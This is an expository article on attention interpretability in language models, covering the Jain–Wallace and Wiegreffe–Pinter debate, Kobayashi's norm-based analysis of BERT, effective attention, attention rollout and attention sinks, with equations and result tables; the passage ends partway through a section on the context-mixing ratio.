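# Goro Kobayashi's norm-based analysis and the debate over attention as explanation

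## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Norm-based analysis is a method for measuring how much each part of an input text contributes to the output of an attention head, a basic component of modern language models. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed it in 2020, when natural language processing researchers were debating what attention can reveal. An attention head gives every part of its input a weight between 0 and 1. These weights are easy to extract and draw as a heatmap, and many researchers read the heatmaps as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this reading is mostly wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not support such a broad conclusion.

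### How a model computes attention weights

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then computes a hidden vector for each position. A hidden vector usually carries information about neighbouring tokens as well as its own, because it represents a word in context.

Attention combines many such vectors into one. In the terms of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each position supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and whatever is gathering the information supplies a third, the query. The model compares the query with each key, which yields one score s per position. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

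α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that the word's position has a large weight α.

Vaswani and colleagues built an architecture, the Transformer, around this operation. The model computes a query for each token and uses it to gather information from the other tokens in the same text. The part of the model that processes the input has six layers, each with eight attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values, so two heads can weight the same sentence differently. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. A residual connection then adds the layer's unchanged input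 to the result, and layer normalization rescales the sum. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, again with a residual connection and normalization. Vaswani and colleagues noted as a "side benefit" that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", because many heads seemed to follow sentence structure.

### What counts as an explanation

That remark concerns what a head attends to, which researchers can study by inspecting weights over many sentences. Why the model called one particular review negative is a different question. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) distinguish global explanation, which gives clues about a model's general behaviour, from local explanation, which accounts for a single decision. Finding a head that reliably tracks syntax helps with global explanation but doesn't establish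 why the model made a particular decision. The 2019 dispute was about local explanation, though people often cite evidence about one kind as if it settled the other.

Local explanations can also be good in two senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives the example of a system whose explanation for forecasting rain is that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this explanation plausible, but it would be faithful if the forecasts really did depend on that reasoning, and the system's designers would badly need to know that.

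The opposite case, a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. Testing whether explanations help users does not catch the problem. They imagine a heatmap that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they could take sensible-looking shading as a sign of a correct answer, even though the shading is unrelated to the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness through indirect measures, which can disagree across tasks and models. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem.

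### The case against attention weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them substantially should change the prediction.

They trained models on seven two-way classification tasks: sentiment in single sentences (SST) and in film reviews (IMDb), adverse drug reactions in tweets, two topic-sorting tasks on news and newsgroup posts, and two diagnosis tasks on hospital discharge summaries (diabetes, and chronic versus acute anemia). They also trained models to answer questions about CNN articles and the short artificial stories of the bAbI benchmark, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden vector h_t at each position.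 A single attention layer gives each position a weight α_t and forms the weighted sum h_α = Σ α_t h_t. An output layer with parameters θ then computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where σ converts the result into a probability.

To test the first expectation, they needed other measures of a word's importance to compare with attention weights. One was the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. The other was leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

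Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. The average τ between them was 0.44 for one class and 0.43 for the other on IMDb, 0.07 and 0.21 on the newsgroup task, and −0.02 on one of the bAbI tasks. Attention also agreed weakly with leave-one-out scores, with an average τ of 0.34 for both classes on IMDb. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention, so the weak agreement is less likely to be due to noise in τ from the many unimportant words in a long text.

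As a control, Jain and Wallace tried a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, with no recurrence. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to 0.67 and 0.68 on IMDb, and to 0.79 and 0.75 on the newsgroup task. So attention weights track word importance fairly well when each vector represents one word, but much less well when the vectors also contain information from the surrounding words. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point with a hypothetical example in which the vector at the position of "movie" is only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good". A large attention weight at that position applies to the whole mixture, but a heatmap wrongly assigns all of it to "movie".

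To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the hidden vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in output. The change was often tiny, even where the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For a large share of texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

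"Attention is not Explanation" opens with the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and its attention fell mostly on "waste", which seems to explain the prediction. With the adversarial weights, attention fell mostly on "was", but the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

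One exception was diabetes diagnosis, where disturbing the weights did change the model's answer, probably because a few words in the record are near-certain signs of the disease. In a parallel paper, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set the largest attention weight to zero and checked whether the model's decision flipped. In the vast majority of cases, it did not.

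### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and did not dispute them. Jain and Wallace had themselves cautioned that gradients are not ground truth and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply made two objections to the experiments with altered weights.

The first objection is that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". The component that computes the weights is trained jointly with the rest of the model, and the hidden vectors and the weights depend on each other. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model and replaced them separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. They concede in their paper that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the attention module's parameters.

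The second objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so the original explanation isn't false just because other weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that such alternatives are almost guaranteed in a two-way classifier, and the equations above show why. Since θ · Σ α_t h_t = Σ α_t (θ · h_t), the prediction depends on the weights only through the weighted average of one number per token, θ · h_t. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so it is easy to find very different weights that preserve this single average while remaining non-negative and summing to 1.

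They then ran four tests of their own, on the classification tasks only. The simplest froze all the attention weights at equal values and retrained the model. On the two topic-sorting tasks, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, because a model that does not need attention is of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. The score fell most on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

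Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. It hardly varied on SST but varied a lot for the negative class of Diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable.

The other two tests go together. To meet their own demand for a consistent adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its training loss was

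TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is a measure of how far their attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between them. They also built a deliberately simple model that looks at each word in isolation, and supplied it with ready-made attention weights as a guide. If the weights mark the words that matter, the simple model should do well with them.

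| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
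| Simple model, weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with weights from the ordinary recurrent model than with weights it learned itself. It usually performed poorly with adversarial weights, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than no guidance. The exception was Anemia, where it scored 0.932 with adversarial weights and 0.931 with the recurrent model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's skew towards positive cases, in which a few highly predictive words are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversarial weights also stayed closer to the originals on Anemia than on the other datasets.

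These results count against the idea that learned attention is arbitrary, but it is less clear that they show faithfulness. The guide test measures whether one model's weights are useful to another model, which is evidence that the weights pick out words relevant to the task. It does not directly test whether the weights describe the computation that produced them. The adversary was also rather successful on IMDb. At the setting used for the guide test, it scored an F1 of 0.905, matching the original model, while its attention weights diverged from the original ones by 0.615 on average, not far below the maximum. On Diabetes, the adversary's own score had already fallen to 0.690 at that setting. The adversary may succeed because the recurrent layer can carry information about an informative word to a neighbouring position, where attention then picks it up. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge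 that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent suggested by Jain and Wallace's method "a considerable exaggeration".

### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is over what would disprove the claim that attention explains predictions, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to two different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so a method that allows two very different explanations of one decision must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter lean more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which is why they insisted on training an entire second model. Either assumption could be wrong. Two networks may reach the same labels by different routes, in which case an adversarially trained network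 with different attention would be a different model, and its weights would describe it faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a verdict of "faithful" or "not faithful" is useful, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

The two sides disagreed less about whether an explanation must be exclusive than their titles suggest. In the first version of their paper, Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the verdict on the film. After Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised the paper in a blog post, Jain and Wallace removed that sentence in a revised version and acknowledged that several plausible explanations may exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that asking for exclusivity makes sense if the aim is a faithful account of how inputs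 lead to outputs, but they thought the demand misplaced where people only want a plausible rationale.

Jain answered the blog post with one of his own, which he and Wiegreffe later summarised in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He admitted that the original paper had assumed faithfulness as a requirement without making this clear enough. He agreed that the attention weights belong to the whole model, but asked why researchers show heatmaps for a handful of examples at all. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

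The reply leaves that question open, because the guide test shows that learned weights tend to fall on useful words, and a word can be useful for a task without determining a particular prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, criticize both sides for not giving their positions a solid theoretical foundation, and both did rely almost entirely on experiments.

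The experiments were also narrow. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only recurrent classifiers, and Jain and Wallace drew their firm conclusions from recurrent models too. These small networks had one attention layer, with one head and one query per text, and passed the weighted sum straight to the output layer. A Transformer computes many sets of attention weights for each text. Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 separate attention patterns when a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 40 heads in each of its 40 layers, reads 100 tokens.

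## Why a large attention weight can contribute little

Much of what researchers first learned about attention in Transformers came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on 3.3 billion tokens of English to predict hidden words and whether one passage followed another. Its standard version has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. BERT adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end, with another [SEP] between passages if there are two.

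### The separator puzzle

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT and recorded the attention weights in every head. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the weight fell on [SEP]. Most segments were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so an even spread would have put about 1/64 of the weight on the pair. Earlier layers put high weight on [CLS], and the last layers put high weight on full stops and commas.

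The heavy attention to [SEP] was odd because a separator carries almost no meaning. Over 90% of the weight from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP], which is evidence against the idea that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend broadly across the passage when they update [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also found that heads with a recognizable function attend to [SEP] when that function does not apply. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

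"What Does BERT Look At?" computes the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small. Slightly changing these weights therefore has little effect on the loss, even though [SEP] receives much of BERT's attention.

The no-op was a side finding for Clark and colleagues, who mainly claimed that particular heads track syntax and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The layer-8 head picked out the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, against 40.0% for the best rule that always guesses a word at a fixed distance. Another head found the earlier mention of a person or thing 65% of the time. Clark and colleagues cited Jain and Wallace's paper but set its question aside, because they wanted to know what information the model had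 learned, not to explain its predictions.

### Splitting a head's output into contributions

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) rearranged the equation for a head's output to explain why a large attention weight can contribute little. An earlier version, titled *Attention Module is Not Only a Weight* (2020), had somewhat different experiments.

Take one head and one position whose vector it is updating. The head receives input vectors x_1 to x_n and gives them weights α_1 to α_n. It turns each input into a value vector by multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant vector:

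v(x) = xW^V + b^V

It then adds up the weighted values. A second matrix, W^O, which is this head's portion of the layer's output matrix, converts the sum back to the size of the model's hidden vectors:

y = (Σ_j α_j v(x_j)) W^O

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Since each α_j is a single number, W^O can move inside the sum:

y = Σ_j α_j f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O

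The layer also adds a vector b^O, which is the same for every input and so does not affect comparisons between tokens. The rest of the output is the sum of one vector per token, α_j f(x_j). Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the Euclidean length of its vector, ||αf(x)||. This equals α||f(x)||, because attention weights are never negative.

A contribution therefore has two factors, α and f(x), and reading α alone ignores the second. The query and key matrices determine α from both the token being updated and the token supplying information, while W^V and W^O determine f(x) from the supplying token alone. Because different matrices produce the two factors, a large α does not guarantee that f(x) is a long vector.

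Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5, 4 and 4. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives contributions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as dominant, but the second contributes 1.5 times as much.

The same equation accounts for the small gradients at [SEP]. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, then the gradient with respect to α_j is g · f(x_j) by the chain rule. When f(x_j) is very short, this product is small however large α_j is. But the product is also small when g is small or at right angles to f(x_j), so showing that f(x_j) is short required measuring it directly.

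### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured α and ||f(x)|| in all 144 heads, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark's group had used. The coefficient of variation of ||f(x)||, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.22, so the lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the mean. If they had been nearly constant, the weights alone would have been a good enough guide. The coefficient for the input vectors x was only 0.12, so most of the variation arises in the transformation f, which stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in the heads they examined.

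A spread of 22% would not by itself cancel a weight many times larger than average, but for special tokens and punctuation, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between α and ||f(x)||, which would be −1 if larger weights always went with shorter vectors. It was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], and −0.25 for full stops and commas. For all other tokens there was almost no relationship (−0.06). In nearly every head that put a heavy weight on [SEP], the transformed vector for [SEP] was short. Measured by ||αf(x)||, the special tokens and punctuation contributed little in most layers.

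The norm-based analysis supports Clark's no-op hypothesis and supplies the mechanism it lacked. Because its weights must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero. The head then adds almost nothing to the old vector, which the residual connection carries forward. The large weights on separators in a heatmap are therefore misleading, because the heads pass on little from those tokens.

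A heavy weight on [SEP] still has an indirect effect, since it leaves less weight for everything else. In the example above, the first token has a weight of 0.8, which leaves only 0.2 for the two tokens with long vectors. Clark's gradients don't capture this because they measure the effect of changing each weight alone, whereas under softmax the other weights shrink when one grows. "No-op" is a fair description of what the head collects from [SEP], but the weight on [SEP] also reduces what the head collects from other tokens.

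The lengths of the vectors also depend on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked tokens by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common first, and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length ||f(x)|| but only 0.06 with attention weight α. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. These figures are averages over all 144 heads, so individual heads may behave differently.

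*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), an early survey of research on BERT, described norms as yielding "a more intuitive interpretation" of attention. It also criticized the common practice of deleting special tokens before analysing the rest, which is unsafe if attention to those tokens matters when the model runs. Norm-based analysis doesn't need to delete separator tokens, because it counts each one only for as much as it contributes.

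### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already found a way to discount attention weight that has no effect on a head's output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, they asked whether one could recover a head's weights from its output. In BERT each value vector contains only 64 numbers, so a head can have at most 64 linearly independent transformed vectors. In a longer text, some of them must be combinations of others, so weight can move between tokens in ways that cancel out exactly. The output, and everything the model computes from it, then stays the same.

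They also showed that once a text exceeds 65 tokens, such shifts generally exist even if the new weights must remain non-negative and sum to 1. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every weight can be lowered slightly without becoming negative. This gives mathematical support to part of Jain and Wallace's case for Transformers, because infinitely many sets of weights can give an identical output. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the alternatives differ greatly from the original weights, as they did in Jain and Wallace's striking examples.

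Brunner and colleagues defined effective attention as what remains of the weights after removing the component that cancels out. Write T for the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors and A for the matrix of weights. The head's output is AT, and A splits into two parts:

A = A^∥ + A^⊥, with A^∥T = 0, so that AT = A^⊥T

The second part, A^⊥, is effective attention. In BERT, using effective attention makes the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 disappear. This agrees with the norm-based result, although the calculation is quite different.

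The two methods give different results on short texts. With fewer than 64 tokens, the transformed vectors are usually independent, so nothing cancels exactly and effective attention is identical to ordinary attention. In the three-token example, it would normally leave the weights at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, even though the first vector is so short. Kobayashi and colleagues make this comparison themselves. Effective attention removes only the part of the weights that has no influence on the output, whereas a norm measures how much each vector contributes, whatever the length of the text. However, effective attention accounts for vectors that cancel one another, which separate norms cannot show.

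*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) later tested the claim that effective attention ignores special tokens. Using BERT on several language-understanding tasks, it found that effective attention ignores [SEP] and punctuation but not [CLS]. Effective weights are also hard to interpret as shares, because some can be negative and they need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the sum at 1 by allowing only cancellations that don't change it. Brunner and colleagues had considered this option but decided against it, because it would no longer cleanly separate the weight that affects the output from the weight that does not.

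### Word alignment as a test

Norm-based analysis reassuringly gives less importance to separators and common words, but there is no reference for how much each token in BERT should contribute. Translation comes closer to having one, because people have marked by hand which German word corresponds to which English word in 508 sentence pairs. Researchers can check whether a translation model's attention picks out the same word pairs. Earlier studies had found that Transformer attention weights matched human alignments poorly.

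Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English Transformers and examined the heads that attend from the English side to the German sentence. The weight-based alignment used α averaged over the heads in a layer, while the norm-based alignment used the length of the sum of the vectors αf(x) from all the heads. They then matched each English word to the German word with the highest score.

At each step, a translation model receives the previous English word and predicts the next, so one can align the German words with either English word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, repeated the setup and added a simpler remedy, which kept the attention weights but set those on the final full stop and the end-of-sentence token to zero. The table gives the alignment error rate, where 0 is a perfect match with the human annotations.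 The last two rows are dedicated word-alignment programs.

| Alignment error rate (%) | English word going in | English word coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Attention weights, final tokens masked | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| fast_align | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Norms align words more accurately than weights in both columns, and for the input word they also do better than fast_align. The advantage is smaller than in the earlier version of the paper, which used different training data and a larger model. That version reported 51.9 for weights and 28.3 for norms, and concluded that this "overturns" the finding that Transformers fail to align words. In the published setup the gap is 4.8 points, and the weight-based score had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across training runs. A variant with eight heads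 per layer instead of four gave a wider gap, with 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms, mainly because the weights did worse.

Masking two uninformative tokens does at least as well as measuring every vector, so much of the norms' advantage in this test probably comes from discounting those tokens. But masking works only if someone already knows which tokens to ignore.

The left-hand column is also less relevant to explanation than it seems. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that aligning with the input word shows how well the model matches a word it already has to its German source, but reveals less about which German words influenced the next prediction. With the output word, norms still have an error of 41.4, far worse than both alignment programs. In the eight-head model, the head with the largest average contribution had an error of 24.9 when aligning the input word and 87.2 when aligning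 the output word.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà go further and argue that attention can align words badly and still explain predictions. In one of their examples, "ladies and gentlemen", the model can predict "gentlemen" from the English alone once it has written "ladies and". A human annotator will still link "gentlemen" to a German word, so an alignment test counts it as an error when the model doesn't attend to that word. At such steps the model attends heavily to the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector is close to zero in every head. The German sentence then contributes little, and the prediction depends on the English already written.

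They checked this by adding small amounts of noise to the German or the English input and measuring how much the predicted probability varied. In their worked example, the words with heavy attention to the final tokens were the ones that depended strongly on the English. Across the whole test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words gave the final tokens more than half of their attention, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. These figures are consistent with the example, since English context often determines a preposition but rarely a number. When they trained the model five times from different random starting points, the token with the near-zero vector was the end-of-sentence token in four runs and the full stop in the fifth.

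Their argument weakens word alignment as a test of explanation for norms and weights equally, but it supports weights less than their conclusion suggests. A reader can infer from a heavy weight on the final token that little is coming from the German sentence only if they know that the token's vector is nearly zero, which is information about the norm. The evidence linking attention to predictions also consists mostly of one sentence and a count by part of speech.

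### What the 2020 paper claimed about explanation

Like Clark's group, Kobayashi and colleagues were mainly interested in what attention captures about language, and they did not present norms as an answer to the dispute over explanation. The published paper mentions the dispute in one sentence of its related work section, citing Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter without siding with either pair. The earlier version cites neither pair.

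The published abstract drops the earlier version's claim that attention modules "behave very intuitively, contrary to previous findings". The change was wise because, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with intuition shows that an account is plausible but not that it is faithful. The algebra is a better argument for norms. The head adds together the vectors αf(x), so their lengths describe its computation more faithfully than the weights do. This holds for the output of one head, but the model's prediction depends on much more computation.

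### First tokens in current language models

BERT reads a whole text at once, but most current language models read from left to right, and their heavy attention weights usually fall on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026), which has Kobayashi as its last author, reports the share of attention heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. With the usual start-of-text marker in place, that share was 93% in Llama-2-7B, 99% in Llama-3.2-3B and 98% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

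The first token has nothing before it, so it must give itself a weight of 1. Kiya and colleagues favour an explanation of sinks that starts from this constraint. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, it became a sink too. The share of heads attending heavily to it rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral.

The short vectors also appear in newer models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors, before multiplication by W^O, in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The first token's vector was typically between 5% and 30% as long as an ordinary token's in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in no fixed order. The sink's position varies in these models, but the sink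 still has the smallest norm.

The cancellation between large weights and short vectors is less complete than one might expect from the BERT results. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector one-fifth the usual length, it contributes 0.18 times the length of an ordinary vector. A hundred other tokens sharing the remaining 0.1 contribute about 0.001 each. Mudarisov and colleagues labelled each head by the token that most often had the largest weighted value vector. This was the first token in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B, so a norm-based ranking would still place the sink first in those heads. In Llama-2-7B, most heads had no such dominant token.

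Researchers disagree about what this remaining contribution does. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes an experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in heads giving it more than 0.75 of their weight, and concludes that the vector carries no useful meaning there. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the vector tends to point slightly away from those of ordinary tokens, and they interpret it as a learned subtraction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, treats the contribution as a shared bias, because nearly every position attends to the sink and so receives the same small shift. It concludes that "low norm does not imply irrelevance".

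The Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in these measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about 7 billion parameters. Some developers have since tried to design models without attention sinks. Kiya and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples.

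## How contributions combine across layers

The vectors αf(x) show how much each position in the text contributes to one head's output. In the first layer, each position represents a single token. In later layers, the vector at each position contains information from several tokens, so a head in layer 8 that gets most of its output from the position of "movie" may be using information from "dull". To connect a prediction to the words of the text, researchers have to trace contributions back through all the earlier layers.

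### Attention rollout

The best-known way to do this is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a few months before Kobayashi's first paper on norms. They average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer to get one matrix A, in which each row holds the weights that one token gives to every token. The residual connection also carries each token's old vector forward, and they represent this with the identity matrix I, in which each token has a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. They then average the two:

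Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices through the layers, Â_L … Â_2 Â_1, gives the share of each final vector that traces back to each input token.

For a two-layer model and the two-token text "so dull", the table shows the rows needed to trace the final vector at "so".

| | Weight on "so" | Weight on "dull" | "so" after averaging with I | "dull" after averaging with I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
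| Layer 1, updating "so" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Layer 1, updating "dull" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Layer 2, updating "so" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In layer 2, the vector at "so" takes 0.8 from its own previous vector, which was 45% "dull", and 0.2 from the previous vector at "dull", which was 95% "dull". The total share from "dull" is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55. A heatmap of layer 2 would show "so" as the more important word, but rollout traces most of the vector to "dull".

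Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between an input token and a later position. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They ranked the words by the importance each method gave them for the [CLS] vector, which the classifier uses, and compared this ranking with input gradients and blank-out scores. Blank-out scores measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when an unknown-word marker replaces a word. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

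| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 3 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with the importance scores better than the weights do. But the first layer's weights do almost as well as rollout through all six layers (0.69 against 0.71 for blank-out, and 0.53 against 0.54 for gradients). This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention tracks word importance better when each vector represents one word. It also suggests that rollout added little to the first layer's weights on this task.

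In the first layer, rollout differs from the raw weights only by the added identity matrix, yet its correlation with blank-out is 0.32, compared with 0.69 for the raw weights. The results evidently depend heavily on how one represents the residual connection.

None of the methods did well on a more realistic model, a compressed version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Their final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

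These agreement tests have the same weakness as Jain and Wallace's, since neither gradients nor blank-out scores are ground truth. Abnar and Zuidema accepted that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, and warned that their methods involve "many simplifying assumptions". Two of these assumptions matter most here. Rollout takes attention weights as input, so it counts a heavy weight on [SEP] in full in every layer, however short the transformed vector is. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each new vector, whatever the model.

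### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested the equal split by extending the norm-based decomposition to the residual connection and layer normalization. The residual connection is easy to include because it adds only one term to the sum, the old vector of the token being updated.

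Layer normalization takes a little more work. It subtracts the mean m of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each entry by a learned scale in γ and adds a learned constant β. Since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, an input y = Σ_j y_j can be split without approximation:

LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, where g(y_j) = γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The pieces and the constant add up exactly to the output. But s(y) depends on the whole sum, so deleting one token would also change the other tokens' pieces. The decomposition describes what the model computed on a given text and does not predict what it would compute on a different one.

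Kobayashi and colleagues then grouped the pieces into two vectors. One, c, is the sum of everything that came from other tokens. The other, o, is everything that came from the token itself, through either attention or the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is

r = ||c|| / (||c|| + ||o||)

The table gives the average ratio on Wikipedia text for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a model with the same design but different training.

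| Context-mixing ratio (%) | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms, attention only | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
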